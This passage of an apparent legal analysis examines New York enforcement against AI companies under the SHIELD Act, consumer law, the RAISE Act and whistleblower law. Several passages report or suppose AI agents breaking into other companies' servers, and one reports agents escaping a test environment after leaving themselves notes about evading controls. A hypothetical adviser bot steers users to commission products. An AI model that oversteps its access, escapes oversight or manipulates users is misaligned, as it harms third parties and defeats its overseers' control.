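- **Old statements.** If a false claim from November 2026 is still on a company's website in January, the office could argue that the company is still making it. No court has ruled on this, and deleting or correcting the claim costs little.
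- **Late discoveries.** If a company learns in January of an incident from December, the clock arguably starts in January, because it runs from knowledge. A careful company would report.

Evidence from 2026 can also support a later case. For example, an October 2026 memo warning that a safety test doesn't work may show that a statement the company made in February 2027 was unreasonable.

### SHIELD Act: safeguards and breach notices

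The SHIELD Act's security section, as published by the New York State Senate, lists what a reasonable safeguards program includes. Administrative safeguards include putting someone in charge of the program, identifying risks, training staff, and choosing capable service providers and requiring them by contract to maintain safeguards. Technical safeguards include assessing risks in software design, detecting and responding to attacks, and regularly testing key controls. Physical safeguards include disposing of private information within a reasonable time after the business no longer needs it. A company also counts as compliant if it follows certain federal or state security rules, such as HIPAA's rules for health records.

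An engineer can compare this list with what she sees at work. She might find that nobody has tested the access controls on the training data since the company built them, or that a labeling contractor receives raw conversations under a contract with no security terms. AI companies are particularly weak on disposal because they tend to keep old chat logs that might be useful for training. A company could argue that future training is a business need, but that argument is weaker if nobody has used the logs for four years.

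The office can sue over poor safeguards even if no breach has occurred. The statute treats the failure as a violation of section 349, and the office can seek civil penalties and an order to fix the problem. New York State Senate's *Civil penalty* (2023) sets the penalties at up to $5,000 per violation, with no overall cap.

Companies also have a separate duty to report data breaches. Under the text published by the New York State Senate, a breach includes unauthorized access to private information, even if nobody copied it. The company must tell affected New Yorkers without unreasonable delay and within 30 days of discovering the breach. It must also notify the Attorney General's office, the Department of State and the State Police. If it is notifying more than 5,000 New York residents at once, it must notify the credit reporting agencies too.

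A company does not have to give notice of an inadvertent disclosure by someone authorized to see the data if it reasonably determines that misuse or harm is unlikely. It must document that decision and keep the record for five years. If more than 500 New Yorkers are affected, it must also send the decision to the Attorney General's office within ten days. A company that uses this exception to avoid an embarrassing notice therefore gives investigators a written account that an insider can contradict.

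If a company fails to notify people, a court can award damages for their actual losses. It can add a penalty only if the company acted knowingly or recklessly. The penalty is the greater of $5,000 or up to $20 per failed notification, with the per-notification total capped at $250,000. Law firm summaries sometimes leave out the requirement of knowledge or recklessness. Warshaw Burstein's *Data Breach Liability in New York* gives the $20 figure and the cap without mentioning it in the same passage. Whistleblowers matter here because they may have the only proof that the company acted knowingly, such as an email in which a manager decides to tell nobody.

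The office generally has three years to sue over a breach, counted from when it learned of the violation or when the company notified it, whichever came first. A complaint through the portal can start that period. The office cannot sue more than six years after the company discovered the breach, unless the company took steps to hide it.

### A breach affecting 40,000 residents

A hypothetical company stores chatbot conversations, unencrypted and under users' names, on a server with a default password. An outsider downloads conversations in which 40,000 New Yorkers discuss their health. Managers learn of the breach and know the law requires notice, but they notify no one. Scammers later use the stolen details to take $600 from each of 400 of those residents, losses that prompt notice would have prevented. The Attorney General's office also proves four distinct failures in the company's security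 program.

| Part of the case | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty for missed notices | 40,000 × $20 = $800,000, reduced to the cap | Up to $250,000 |
| Losses of residents who got no notice | 400 × $600 | $240,000 |
| Penalty for poor safeguards | 4 × $5,000 | Up to $20,000 |
| Total | | Up to $510,000 |

The cap takes effect at 12,500 missed notices (12,500 × $20 = $250,000), so concealing a larger breach does not increase this penalty. For 40,000 residents, the capped penalty comes to $6.25 each. If the company had notified 35,000 people on time and recklessly missed the other 5,000, the maximum would be 5,000 × $20, or $100,000. If it had missed all 40,000 through an honest mistake, it would owe no penalty for the missed notices but could still owe the $240,000.

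The safeguards figure is the least certain because the statute doesn't define a violation. The office could argue that each resident whose data the company failed to protect counts as one violation, which would make the penalty 40,000 × $5,000, or $200 million. A court would probably be reluctant to impose that total, and the company could invoke the constitutional ban on excessive fines. Still, the $5,000 penalty is the main financial risk, and a company that budgets only for the $250,000 cap has underestimated it. Legal fees, security repairs and lost customers would add to the cost whatever the penalty.

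### Consumer law: safety claims and unfair practices

New York courts treat a safety claim as deceptive under section 349 if it would mislead a reasonable consumer in a way that matters to the consumer's decision. The Attorney General does not have to prove that the company intended to deceive. A promise that customers' conversations are never used for training is deceptive if an engineer can identify the pipeline that uses them. A slogan such as "safety is our priority" is much harder to prove false. For every specific safety claim, marketing staff should know who can confirm that it is still true.

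The section's newer ban on unfair and abusive practices took effect on February 17, 2026. New York State Senate's *Deceptive acts and practices unlawful* (2025) defines a practice as unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, people cannot reasonably avoid the injury, and benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it. Injury to people who are not consumers also counts. If a company keeps selling an agent that it knows sometimes deletes customers' files, it may be acting unfairly even if its advertising makes no promise about files.

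A practice is abusive if it materially interferes with someone's ability to understand a product's terms, or takes unreasonable advantage of their lack of understanding, inability to protect their own interests, or reasonable reliance on the company. An AI financial adviser might qualify if users trust it to act for them but it steers them toward products that pay its maker a commission.

The legislature intended the wider law to protect more than shoppers. The law's statement of purpose, reproduced in FindLaw's *Purpose and intent of article*, mentions small businesses, nonprofits and harm to "wider society". The Attorney General can seek an injunction, restitution and penalties of up to $5,000 per violation, though it is again unclear how violations would be counted. Injured individuals can sue only over deceptive practices. A company has a complete defense if federal rules cover the practice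 and it complies with them, but this will seldom help where no federal rule addresses the AI system.

### Section 63(12) and the AI agent that breaks in

Section 63(12) of the Executive Law lets the Attorney General sue over repeated fraud or illegality. On five days' notice, she can ask a state trial court to order the conduct stopped and award restitution and damages, according to the New York State Senate's *General duties* (2025). The section contains no civil penalty, so any fine has to come from another law.

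The office can use the section in two ways. One is to sue directly for fraud, which the section defines broadly enough to include concealment and suppression. Trump University, a real estate training business, argued that the section did not create a fraud claim of its own. According to NY Daily Record (2019), a New York appeals court rejected that argument in 2016 and treated the section as a "catchall" against fraud.

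The other way is to show that the company repeatedly violated some other law. In a lawsuit over Citibank's treatment of customers who lost money to online scams, James relied on the federal Electronic Fund Transfer Act. Judge J. Paul Oetken (2025), in *Opinion and Order*, let part of the case proceed, quoting an earlier ruling that under section 63(12) "any conduct which violates state or federal law is actionable". The bank appealed, and according to Adams and Reese's *Does Regulation E apply to Consumer Online Wire Transfers?*, the issue is whether the federal statute covers wire transfers that consumers start online. Perera (2026), in *Citi Tells 2nd Circ. EFTA Exempts Wire Transfers 'End-To-End'*, reported that the judges seemed responsive to the bank's position at the April hearing. A win for the bank would not stop the office from using federal laws, but it would illustrate the main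 weakness of the approach, which is that the office has to prove every element of the federal law it relies on.

That weakness matters for the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which the alert named. Its main provisions apply to someone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorization and obtains information or causes damage. An AI agent is not a legal person, so the office would have to show that the company, through its people, had the necessary intent. How well the law fits depends on what they knew:

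- **The company told the agent to get in.** If staff give an agent stolen passwords and tell it to collect a rival's price list, the agent is a tool, and the law fits about as well as it would for any other hacking software.
- **The company had no idea.** If an agent with an ordinary task finds a flaw in a stranger's server and uses it, nobody at the company intended the access. The claim will probably fail, even if the testing was careless.
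- **The company knew and carried on.** If logs show the agent entering other companies' systems every week, and managers keep running it because the results are good, the office can argue that they intended what they knew would happen. No court has settled how far that argument goes for AI agents.

New York's criminal law has a similar problem. It covers a person who knowingly causes someone else's computer to be used without authorization. That wording fits cases involving an agent better, but the person must still act knowingly.

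A claim under the unfair practices rule in section 349 may work better against a careless developer. The rule does not require proof of intent, covers injury to people who are not the developer's customers, and carries a penalty. The office would have to prove that the break-ins caused or were likely to cause substantial injury, which is easier if the agent copied patient records than if it looked at an empty test server. If the agent reached New Yorkers' private information, the business that owns the data may also have to send breach notices, and that business will want to know whose agent it was.

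An unanswered warning is therefore the most dangerous document for a company that runs agents. Once an engineer has reported a break-in in writing, a second one looks deliberate, even if the first was an accident.

### Practices that are dangerous but legal

Suppose a lab cuts its safety testing for a new model from eight weeks to one because a competitor is about to release. The lab has made no public promise about how long it would test, its framework requires only "appropriate" testing, and no private data are involved. A researcher who thinks this is reckless writes to the Attorney General's office. She may be right that it is reckless, but no statute requires eight weeks of testing.

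The office would first check whether the practice is legal. From 2027, the company may be violating the RAISE Act if its framework does not describe its testing "in detail". If the company once told customers that it tests every model for two months, the office has a deception claim. It could also argue that releasing a barely tested model is unfair because it is likely to cause substantial injury. The rule against unfair practices is the closest thing New York has to a general safety standard for AI, but such a claim is hard to win before anything has gone wrong. The statute uses the federal meaning of "substantial injury", which excludes speculative harm but can include a significant risk of concrete harm. A researcher's general fear of catastrophe would not meet that test, but results showing that the model gives working instructions for an attack on a hospital network might.

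A company that believes it has done nothing illegal may still have to produce its test results if the office subpoenas them while considering a case under section 349 or 63(12). If the office finds a plausible violation, it can sue or accept an assurance of discontinuance, a written commitment to stop the practice. Breaking that commitment counts as initial proof that the company violated the law. The office can accept an assurance only where it has authority to bring a civil case, so it could not properly use one to impose eight weeks of testing on a lab that had broken no law. But a lab facing an arguable case might agree to longer testing to end the matter.

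The Attorney General can also investigate without suspecting a violation. Section 63(8) of the Executive Law lets her inquire into matters of "public peace, public safety and public justice" if the governor approves. She can demand documents and compel witnesses to testify, and ignoring a subpoena without reasonable cause is a misdemeanor. Because Governor Hochul would have to approve an inquiry into an AI lab, the decision would be political as well as legal. The section doesn't penalize the dangerous practice itself or let the Attorney General order the lab to stop it. It also restricts what investigators and witnesses may disclose, so the public might learn little from the inquiry at first.

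The office could also ask the legislature to close the gap, or refer the complaint to DIGIT, which can write regulations under the RAISE Act, including new reporting requirements. Neither a new law nor new regulations would come in time to delay the release the researcher was worried about.

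## How far the alert signals enforcement

Law firms read the alert as a sign that scrutiny of AI companies is rising, which some had been forecasting for months. Orrick (2026), for example, told clients in January that state attorneys general would stay active that year, with AI among their main concerns. Law firms benefit when clients expect trouble, but what the attorneys general did next showed that the forecast was right about the states as a group, especially regarding OpenAI. There is less reason to expect New York to act against any other particular company.

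### Other states: from letters to lawsuits

In December 2025, dozens of state attorneys general wrote to 13 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about chatbots that flatter users or reinforce their delusions. They asked for better testing and independent audits. Such a letter has no legal force, but a company that receives one can no longer claim it wasn't warned.

The lawsuits began six months later, when Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on June 1, 2026. The state accused them of hiding serious risks from the public and "suppressing internal safety warnings", according to the Florida Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*. An employee who wrote one of those warnings would be a strong witness, which helps explain why an attorney general might publicly call for whistleblowers.

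In July, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. By August 4, 15 state attorneys general had told OpenAI to preserve its records of the break-in, including notes an agent had left itself about escaping its controls (Stan, 2026, *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack*). Alabama had issued a subpoena by August 24 (Gold, 2026, *OpenAI subpoenaed by Alabama attorney general over Hugging Face hack*). In the autumn, Delaware's Department of Justice opened an investigation, a year after it had approved OpenAI's for-profit restructuring (Baker, 2026, *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*).

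California moved fastest from public statements to a lawsuit. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in September. On September 30 he told a business conference that his office was looking "very closely" at OpenAI and Anthropic and called the matter "a top priority", according to Cheng (2026) in *California AG Rob Bonta 'Looking Very Closely' at OpenAI, Anthropic*. His office subpoenaed OpenAI almost immediately, as Duball reported on October 2 in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. Bonta sued on November 16, 47 days after his conference remarks. In *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), the California Attorney General's Office accuses OpenAI of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards. The suit includes a public nuisance claim, according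 to Barmann (2026) in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*. States have long used that doctrine against businesses whose conduct endangers the community at large, so the claim could cover harm to people who never used the product.

Bonta's remark is better evidence than most official remarks because he acted on it within seven weeks, though he sued only one of the two companies he had named.

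At least eight other states sued OpenAI in October under their consumer protection laws. AsiaOne's *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children* (2026), an Associated Press report, names Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Most of their allegations concern harm to teenagers and other vulnerable users. The states also say OpenAI misled people into believing ChatGPT undergoes adequate safety testing, and they cite the agents that hacked other companies. Oregon sued in November over child safety, according to Campbell's *Oregon is the latest state to sue OpenAI over child safety* (2026). Counting Florida and California, at least 11 states had sued OpenAI by November 17.

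These suits could be lucrative for the states. In August, Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement over teenagers' use of social media, which resolved claims by nearly every state. A settlement that large gives other attorneys general a reason to join the next coalition. Still, all 11 states sued the same company, the maker of the world's most popular chatbot, and ten of them sued after a break-in that made headlines. A less prominent company, such as one that sells scheduling software to dentists, can't infer much about its own risk from these suits.

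### New York's own AI cases

On June 12, three months before the alert, James's office subpoenaed OpenAI as part of an investigation by 42 attorneys general. The subpoena demanded documents on advertising, user engagement, consumer and health data, the treatment of minors and older people, deep-learning models, and internal policies (Stan, *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing*, 2026). OpenAI said it was cooperating (HNGN, *A coalition of state attorneys general is investigating OpenAI over ChatGPT*, 2026).

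James's office had already asked OpenAI for its internal policies, so an employee who used the portal in September could tell investigators which documents existed and whether the company had handed over the important ones. James has not said that she issued the alert for this purpose, but it would be a sensible use of it.

New York was not among the states the Associated Press named in October. It may be waiting to finish its investigation or prefer to negotiate as part of the larger coalition. Either explanation would be consistent with Gibson Dunn's review of the attorney general's work in 2025, which describes an office that often cooperates with other states and increasingly prefers reforms and outside monitors to fines alone.

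In October, James and other attorneys general asked a bankruptcy court to protect users of Character.AI, a chatbot company that was up for sale. The request was not a lawsuit against a developer over safety. *New York AG seeks child safety and privacy safeguards in Character.AI bankruptcy* (2026) reports that a buyer could acquire millions of sensitive conversations and voice recordings. The coalition wants age checks, a chance for users to delete their data before a sale, and limits on training AI with private conversations. The court had not ruled when the filing became public.

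The office's earlier work on automated pricing is an example of a public alert followed within months by an investigation of a named company. In 2025, according to Gibson Dunn, the office issued consumer alerts about algorithms that set prices using shoppers' personal data, before a state disclosure law took effect that November. Axios' *Spotlight on New York* (2026) reported that by January 9, 2026, James was investigating Instacart, a grocery delivery company, over claims that it charged shoppers different prices for the same product.

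All of this work concerns consumers' children, their data and the prices they pay. A company whose chatbot talks to teenagers, or that stores intimate conversations, therefore has more reason to expect a letter from the Attorney General than one whose main weakness is its testing for biological weapons risk. That could change after January 1, 2027, when the office can start enforcing the RAISE Act.

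### The new enforcement unit

On November 17, James announced the AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement and Transparency Unit, or ASSET. It will lead enforcement of the RAISE Act, propose new policies, and provide technical expertise to investigators elsewhere in the office. Cristy Phillips, previously special counsel in the office's Economic Justice Division, will run it. The unit is part of that division and will work closely with the Bureau of Internet and Technology, the office's team for online privacy and fraud.

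ASSET is the best evidence that New York intends to follow up, because a permanent unit costs far more than a press release and its leader's reputation depends on bringing cases. It also gives the office a place to send complaints about AI models. Before November, a lawyer who opened such a complaint might have had nobody to ask whether an engineer's account of a sandbox escape made sense.

The unit was still hiring when James announced it, and neither StateScoop nor *New York creates AI enforcement unit to target scams and privacy threats* reported a headcount or a budget. The team may be small at first, and it will have a lot to do. Besides the RAISE Act, it will help enforce rules on how chatbots respond to users who mention suicide, a law on chatbot features that are unsafe for children (from June 2027), restrictions on intimate images made with AI, and a requirement to disclose AI performers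 in advertisements. It will also work on investment scams that use fake celebrity videos. Victims of those scams have already lost money, and their cases are much easier to explain to a judge than a dispute about the wording of a safety framework.

In *Here's What My Office Did This Week*, James (2026) described the unit as focusing on privacy, scams, cybersecurity and online safety, and did not mention the RAISE Act. The same post covers a lawsuit over forced labor at a former hotel in Rochester, the arrest of a real estate broker, and a landlord banned from renting out homes. An attorney general with that range of duties will not investigate every AI company that someone complains about.

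### The Department of Financial Services

DIGIT, the department's new AI office, gives the state a second enforcer. Alston & Bird stresses that the RAISE Act extends the department's authority to large AI developers outside finance. The department has a reputation for tough enforcement. In January 2023, Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, agreed to pay it a $50 million penalty and spend another $50 million on compliance.

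That record is only a partial guide. Coinbase held a license from the department, which could examine its books and ultimately revoke the license. A frontier developer files a disclosure statement but needs no license, and only the Attorney General can seek the RAISE Act's large penalties.

DIGIT will matter more as a source of information for James's office because, as EconoTimes notes, it will oversee both registration and incident reports. Developers will fund this oversight, so DIGIT should be less exposed to budget cuts than most new state offices. Registration will also lead to enforcement without any whistleblower, because a lab that is widely known to exceed the thresholds but is missing from the public list on January 2 will be an obvious first case.

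Whistleblowers become useful where a company has told DIGIT nothing. No registry can reveal an incident that managers decided not to report.

### What followed the 2022 cryptocurrency call

James made her appeal to cryptocurrency workers on August 1, 2022, so four years of hindsight are now available. CoinGeek reported that she pointed to the collapse of the Terra and Luna tokens and to lenders that had frozen customers' withdrawals. These were her office's main settlements over the following three years:

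| Company | Lawsuit | Settlement |
|---|---|---|
| Nexo, a lender | September 2022 | About $24 million, shared with other states, January 2023 |
| Coin Cafe, a trading platform | None | $4.3 million in refunds, May 2023 |
| CoinEx, an exchange | February 2023 | $1.7 million, June 2023 |
| KuCoin, an exchange | March 2023 | $22 million, December 2023 |
| Genesis, a lender | October 2023 | Up to $2 billion for its creditors, May 2024 |
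| Gemini, an exchange | October 2023 | About $50 million, June 2024 |
| Galaxy Digital, an investment firm | None | $200 million, March 2025 |

They total about $2.3 billion, almost 87 percent of it from Genesis. In January 2023 James also sued Alex Mashinsky, the founder of the failed lender Celsius, for defrauding investors. He later received a 12-year prison sentence in a separate federal case.

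Enforcement did follow the call, beginning with Nexo only eight weeks later, but it is much harder to show that the call caused it. As far as the public knows, none of these cases began with a worker's tip. For CoinEx and KuCoin, the office did not need one, because its investigators could open accounts from New York and trade on the platforms themselves. Genesis had publicly stopped withdrawals in November 2022. Tips may still have helped, but nobody outside the office can tell, because it keeps whistleblowers' identities confidential.

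James was also pursuing the crypto industry well before the August 2022 call. She had already shut down Coinseed, a trading app, and reached a settlement with Bitfinex and Tether. According to CoinGeek, she had sent letters to Nexo and Celsius in 2021, so her first two targets after the call were companies she had been watching for about a year. The AI alert also looks like part of a campaign already under way, because the OpenAI subpoena preceded it by three months. On this precedent, the companies most at risk are those the office has already contacted.

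The legal position is different for AI companies than it was for cryptocurrency firms. James could use the Martin Act against cryptocurrency firms, a 1921 statute that lets her pursue securities fraud without proving intent. Many of the platforms had plainly failed to register, and investors had lost measurable sums. In AI, the registration duty starts only in January 2027, and many of the dangers that worry insiders have not yet harmed anyone. Cases about frontier safety should therefore be fewer and slower than the cryptocurrency cases were, though cases about leaked data or false advertising need not be.

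The targets' resources differ too. Coinseed's founder complained to the press that his start-up could not afford lawyers to fight James's office, whereas OpenAI can. Because the office has a small AI team, it may pursue a few smaller companies first to win early results and establish how the new laws work. Mid-sized AI companies could therefore face enforcement before the big labs do.

### Election-year politics

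James issued the alert less than seven weeks before the November 3, 2026 election, in which her office was on the ballot. Four days after the alert, she appeared with Governor Hochul, who was also up for election, at a press conference on the RAISE Act. Voters were anxious about AI, and an attorney general could respond with a press release that did not commit her to any action. She named no target and announced no case with the alert.

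That is a fair reason to discount the alert, but only slightly. The cryptocurrency call also came in an election year, about three months before the vote, and her office was still reaching settlements in 2025. She announced ASSET two weeks after the 2026 election, too late to affect the vote. The silence about targets is weak evidence either way, since attorneys general normally keep investigations confidential until they sue or settle. The public learned of the June subpoena from the press.

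### The federal order against state AI laws

On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order intended to stop states from regulating AI. It told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to identify the laws it considered most burdensome. Federal agencies were to consider withholding some grants from states with such laws. The order also called for a federal statute to override state AI laws, with an exception for child safety. Eight days later, Hochul signed the RAISE Act, which CIO Dive described as the first state AI law enacted after the order.

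A year later, the order had not stopped New York from amending the Act, opening registration and setting up ASSET. It also had not stopped states with Republican and Democratic attorneys general from suing OpenAI. In June a coalition of state lawmakers urged Congress to reject the Great American AI Act, which StateScoop describes as a proposal to override state AI laws. That proposal was still a draft in mid-November. James had earlier joined attorneys general of both parties in opposing federal limits on state AI safeguards.

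Even a successful challenge to the RAISE Act would leave much of the Attorney General's power intact. The October lawsuits rely on general consumer protection laws, which apply to AI companies just as they apply to car dealers. New York's equivalents, section 349 and section 63(12), are not specific to AI, and neither is the SHIELD Act. Congress could limit their use against AI developers by statute, but that would be a much bigger step than overriding a few AI laws. A company counting on federal preemption would still need to check which of its legal risks preemption would remove.

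Federal policy may even give the states new evidence. Duball reports that companies have begun adopting a self-regulatory safety framework that Trump laid out. If a company publicly claims to follow the framework and an employee can show that it doesn't, James could treat the claim as deceptive under section 349. The Federal Trade Commission was also reportedly stepping up its own investigation of OpenAI and other developers in the autumn of 2026, so the states are not the only enforcers.

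### Events that should change a company's estimate

A public New York case against some AI company by the end of 2027 is likely. For most individual companies, the chance of being the defendant is small. Several events should raise a company's estimate:

- **New York sues OpenAI, or settles with it.** The terms would show which practices the office objects to, and other attorneys general could demand the same from competitors. After its own settlement, Meta quickly urged its rivals to adopt similar child-safety measures.
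- **James brings a first case under the RAISE Act.** A case about a missing registration would be routine. A case about a developer that broke its own safety framework would mean that the office can obtain and understand internal evidence, probably with an insider's help.
- **A California court lets Bonta's public nuisance claim proceed.** Other states would then have a tested way to sue over dangerous development that harmed no customer.
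- **ASSET hires engineers, or James publishes its budget.** Either would show whether the unit can handle several technical investigations at once.

Other events should lower the estimated risk of enforcement. A court order blocking the RAISE Act would remove the main threat to frontier developers, but companies with poor data security would still be exposed. A federal statute that also restricted general consumer protection claims would reduce the risk far more. If California's suit fails early, states will probably be more cautious about novel legal theories. And if ASSET spends its first year only on celebrity scams and children's chatbots, a company that sells AI tools to other businesses can reasonably worry a little less.

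Events inside the company should count for more than any of these. An agent that breaks into someone else's server, a researcher who resigns publicly, or a written warning that no manager has answered will raise the risk of enforcement more than a new unit in Albany or Manhattan. A lack of public action from New York should not reassure anyone for some time, because James sued Genesis and Gemini more than 14 months after her cryptocurrency call. The same interval after the AI alert would end in December 2027.

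## Which reports the law protects

Workers in New York who answer the alert depend mainly on Section 740 of the Labor Law for protection against retaliation. It covers more of the complaints that AI workers are likely to make than California's SB 53 does. But a worker who reports through the Attorney General's portal without first trying to tell her employer can lose the law's protection.

### Who counts as an employee

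Section 740 protects people who work for pay under an employer's control and direction. It also protects former employees and individual independent contractors who are not employers themselves (New York State Senate, *Retaliatory action by employers; prohibition*). A freelance red-teamer, whom a lab pays to attack its model and find weaknesses, is therefore covered unless she has employees. An unpaid adviser probably isn't covered, because the definition requires "wages or other remuneration".

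Section 740 may not protect people who work for outside testing firms when they report a lab, because it covers reports about a practice "of the employer", and their employer is the testing firm. Suppose a tester reports a lab to the Attorney General's office and the testing firm fires him to keep the lab as a client. The firm can argue that he reported the lab's practice, not its own. He could answer that the firm took part in the practice, or that the lab directed his work closely enough to be his employer too, but neither argument is certain to succeed.

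### What a worker may report, and to whom

The law protects two kinds of report. The first concerns a practice that the worker reasonably believes violates a law, rule or regulation. This includes any federal, state or local law, executive order or court ruling, so the report doesn't have to be about safety. The second concerns a practice that she reasonably believes poses "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety", even if the practice is legal. The statute doesn't define "substantial" or "specific", and it sets no minimum number of victims.

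The reasonable-belief standard dates from January 2022. Before then, workers had to show an actual violation that also created a substantial and specific danger, according to Vote Smart's *Governor Hochul Signs Legislation Protecting Employees from Retaliation*. In *Bordell v. General Electric* (1996), the Court of Appeals confirmed that a reasonable belief was not enough. Decisions from before 2022 are therefore a poor guide to current protections, and a company that relies on one to dismiss a worker who was mistaken about the law takes a large risk.

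A worker does not need to cite a specific law. In *Webb-Weber v. Community Action for Human Services* (2014), the Court of Appeals let a worker's claim proceed although her complaint did not name the law her employer had allegedly broken. She did have to identify the practice she objected to. An email saying that "the access logs for the medical data have been off since March" is therefore more useful to a worker than one that cites statutes without giving facts.

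The report must go to a supervisor or a public body. A supervisor is someone who directs the worker or a manager with authority to correct the violation, so telling a colleague who is neither doesn't count. Public bodies include legislatures, courts, prosecutors, police and government agencies. The Attorney General's office qualifies, as do the SEC and DIGIT, the state office that administers the RAISE Act. The list covers only federal, state and local bodies, so it excludes the UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests leading models.

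The law also protects a worker who threatens to report, who gives information to a public body that is already investigating, or who objects to a practice or refuses to take part in it. Section 740 covers a threat such as "fix this or I'm going to the Attorney General" if the underlying belief is reasonable, even if managers hear it as blackmail. Protection applies even if finding the problem was part of the worker's job. AI companies employ teams to look for dangers in their models, and a company cannot defend firing a team member over a warning by arguing that the warning was only routine work.

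### Telling the employer first

Before a worker reports to a public body, she must make a good-faith effort to tell a supervisor about the practice and give the company a reasonable chance to correct it. The statute doesn't specify how long the company should have. That presumably depends on the problem, since a company can close an exposed server in an hour but may need weeks to repair a testing program.

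She can skip this step if any of these is true:

- there is an imminent and serious danger to public health or safety
- she reasonably believes that telling the supervisor would lead to the destruction of evidence or other concealment
- the practice could reasonably be expected to endanger the welfare of a minor
- she reasonably believes that telling the supervisor would lead to physical harm to her or someone else
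- she reasonably believes that the supervisor already knows and will not correct the practice.

Three of the exceptions depend on what the worker reasonably believes, but the first seems to require that the danger actually be imminent and serious. A researcher who bypasses her manager because she thinks a model is about to help someone attack a hospital could lose her protection if a jury decides she was wrong. She would be safer with a dated email showing that her manager knew and refused to act. The exception for minors may often allow staff at companies with teenage chatbot users to go to the state first.

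The duty to tell the employer first applies only to disclosures to a public body, and not when that body is already investigating the practice. An OpenAI employee who answers questions in the multistate investigation that James's office joined in June 2026 therefore probably doesn't need to tell a manager first. It is less clear whether an unsolicited complaint through the portal would count as part of an existing investigation, especially if the worker didn't know about the investigation.

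A company that discovers a worker went straight to the portal should not assume it may punish her. She may have had a reason the company doesn't know about, such as having already told a supervisor who never passed her concern on. Other laws may also protect the same report even if she told no one at the company.

### What a worker can win

Section 740 bars employers from retaliating against a former employee by trying to harm her current or future employment, such as by calling her new boss with a warning. The ban also covers threats to report the immigration status of a worker or her family, which matters at companies that employ researchers on visas.

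A worker has two years to sue and can demand a jury. The court can order the employer to:

- stop the retaliation
- give the worker her old job or an equivalent one, with full benefits and seniority, or pay her future wages instead of reinstating her
- pay lost wages, benefits and other remuneration
- pay her legal costs and attorney's fees
- pay a civil penalty of up to $10,000
- pay punitive damages, if the violation was willful, malicious or wanton.

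Lost pay is likely to cost an AI company far more than the civil penalty. An engineer who earns $300,000 a year in salary and another $500,000 a year in shares would lose $1.2 million if she were out of work for 18 months and a court counted the shares as remuneration. The worker also risks losing money by suing, because the court can make her pay the employer's legal fees if her case had no basis in law or fact.

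An employer can defend itself by showing that it acted for a reason unrelated to the employee's report, but the statute doesn't specify how strong the proof must be or what happens when the employer also had a retaliatory reason.

Every employer must post a notice of these rights in a "well-lighted" place where staff and job applicants will see it. The New York State Department of Labor publishes a ready-made version, *Notice of Employee Rights, Protections, and Obligations Under Labor Law Section 740*. If a firm's only New York worker works from home, the firm should also email her the notice, since she won't see the posted copy.

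### The RAISE Act has no whistleblower clause

The RAISE Act does not protect whistleblowers, though some early summaries say it does. The final text published by the New York State Senate does not ban retaliation or give workers a right to sue.

Whistleblower Network News' *New York’s Proposed RAISE Act Includes Employee Protections for AI Whistleblowers* (2025) accurately described the bill in May 2025, when it still had a section on employees. That version, New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), prohibited large developers from stopping workers from reporting an unreasonable or substantial risk of "critical harm" to the company or the Attorney General, or punishing them for doing so. Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The protection applied even if the developer had complied with the law, and it covered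 corporate officers and some unpaid advisers. Workers did not have to tell the company first. A developer that retaliated could owe the worker up to $10,000 per violation.

The bill's final 2025 version did not include that section. The New York State Senate printed that version on June 9 and passed it three days later, according to Open States, which tracks state legislation. The 2026 amendment did not restore the section, so any policy or training slide that tells staff "the RAISE Act protects you" is wrong and needs correcting.

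The RAISE Act still helps whistleblowers indirectly because it is a law, and from January 1, 2027, Section 740 will protect a worker who reasonably believes her employer is violating the Act. A large frontier developer must follow its own safety framework, so each promise in the framework adds to what its workers can safely report. Section 740 will also protect a worker who reports that a smaller frontier developer hid a critical safety incident, even though the Act sets no fine for that.

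DIGIT must also set up a way for the public to report critical safety incidents. It must review reports from developers but only "may" review those from the public, so a worker who wants an investigation would be wise to tell the Attorney General's office as well.

Reports made in the last weeks of 2026 are harder to classify. A worker who complains in December that her company has no published framework is reporting something that isn't yet illegal. She could argue that she reasonably believed it was, since the governor had signed the law months earlier, but she would be better protected if she waited until January or reported a specific danger.

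### California's SB 53

*California SB 53* (California Legislature, 2025) has whistleblower rules that matter to New York companies with staff in California. It gives special protection to a "covered employee", someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents at a frontier developer. Other employees rely on section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code, an older law that applies to every industry.

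| | Section 740 (New York) | SB 53 (California) | Section 1102.5 (California) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is protected | Employees, former employees and individual contractors | Covered employees of frontier developers | Employees generally |
| Reports of illegal conduct | Any law | SB 53's own requirements | Violations of law generally |
| Reports of legal dangers | Substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | The same, but only if it results from a catastrophic risk | None |
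| Outside recipients | Any federal, state or local public body | The Attorney General or a federal authority | Government and law enforcement agencies |
| Employer must hear first | Usually | No | No |

SB 53 defines catastrophic risk much as the RAISE Act does, with the same threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that this wording seems to exclude a risk of 49 deaths. The wording also seems to exclude a model that might kill hundreds of people in separate incidents over time. New York's whistleblower law can cover a danger of significant harm to one person.

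Critics said that late amendments left most workers without protection. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that the amendments narrowed who was eligible. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's September 2025 analysis, *SB 53*, lists the removal of contractors among amendments meant to satisfy the bill's opponents. Luskin (2025) objects in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* that the law also leaves out consultants, external auditors and employees whose work doesn't directly address critical safety incidents.

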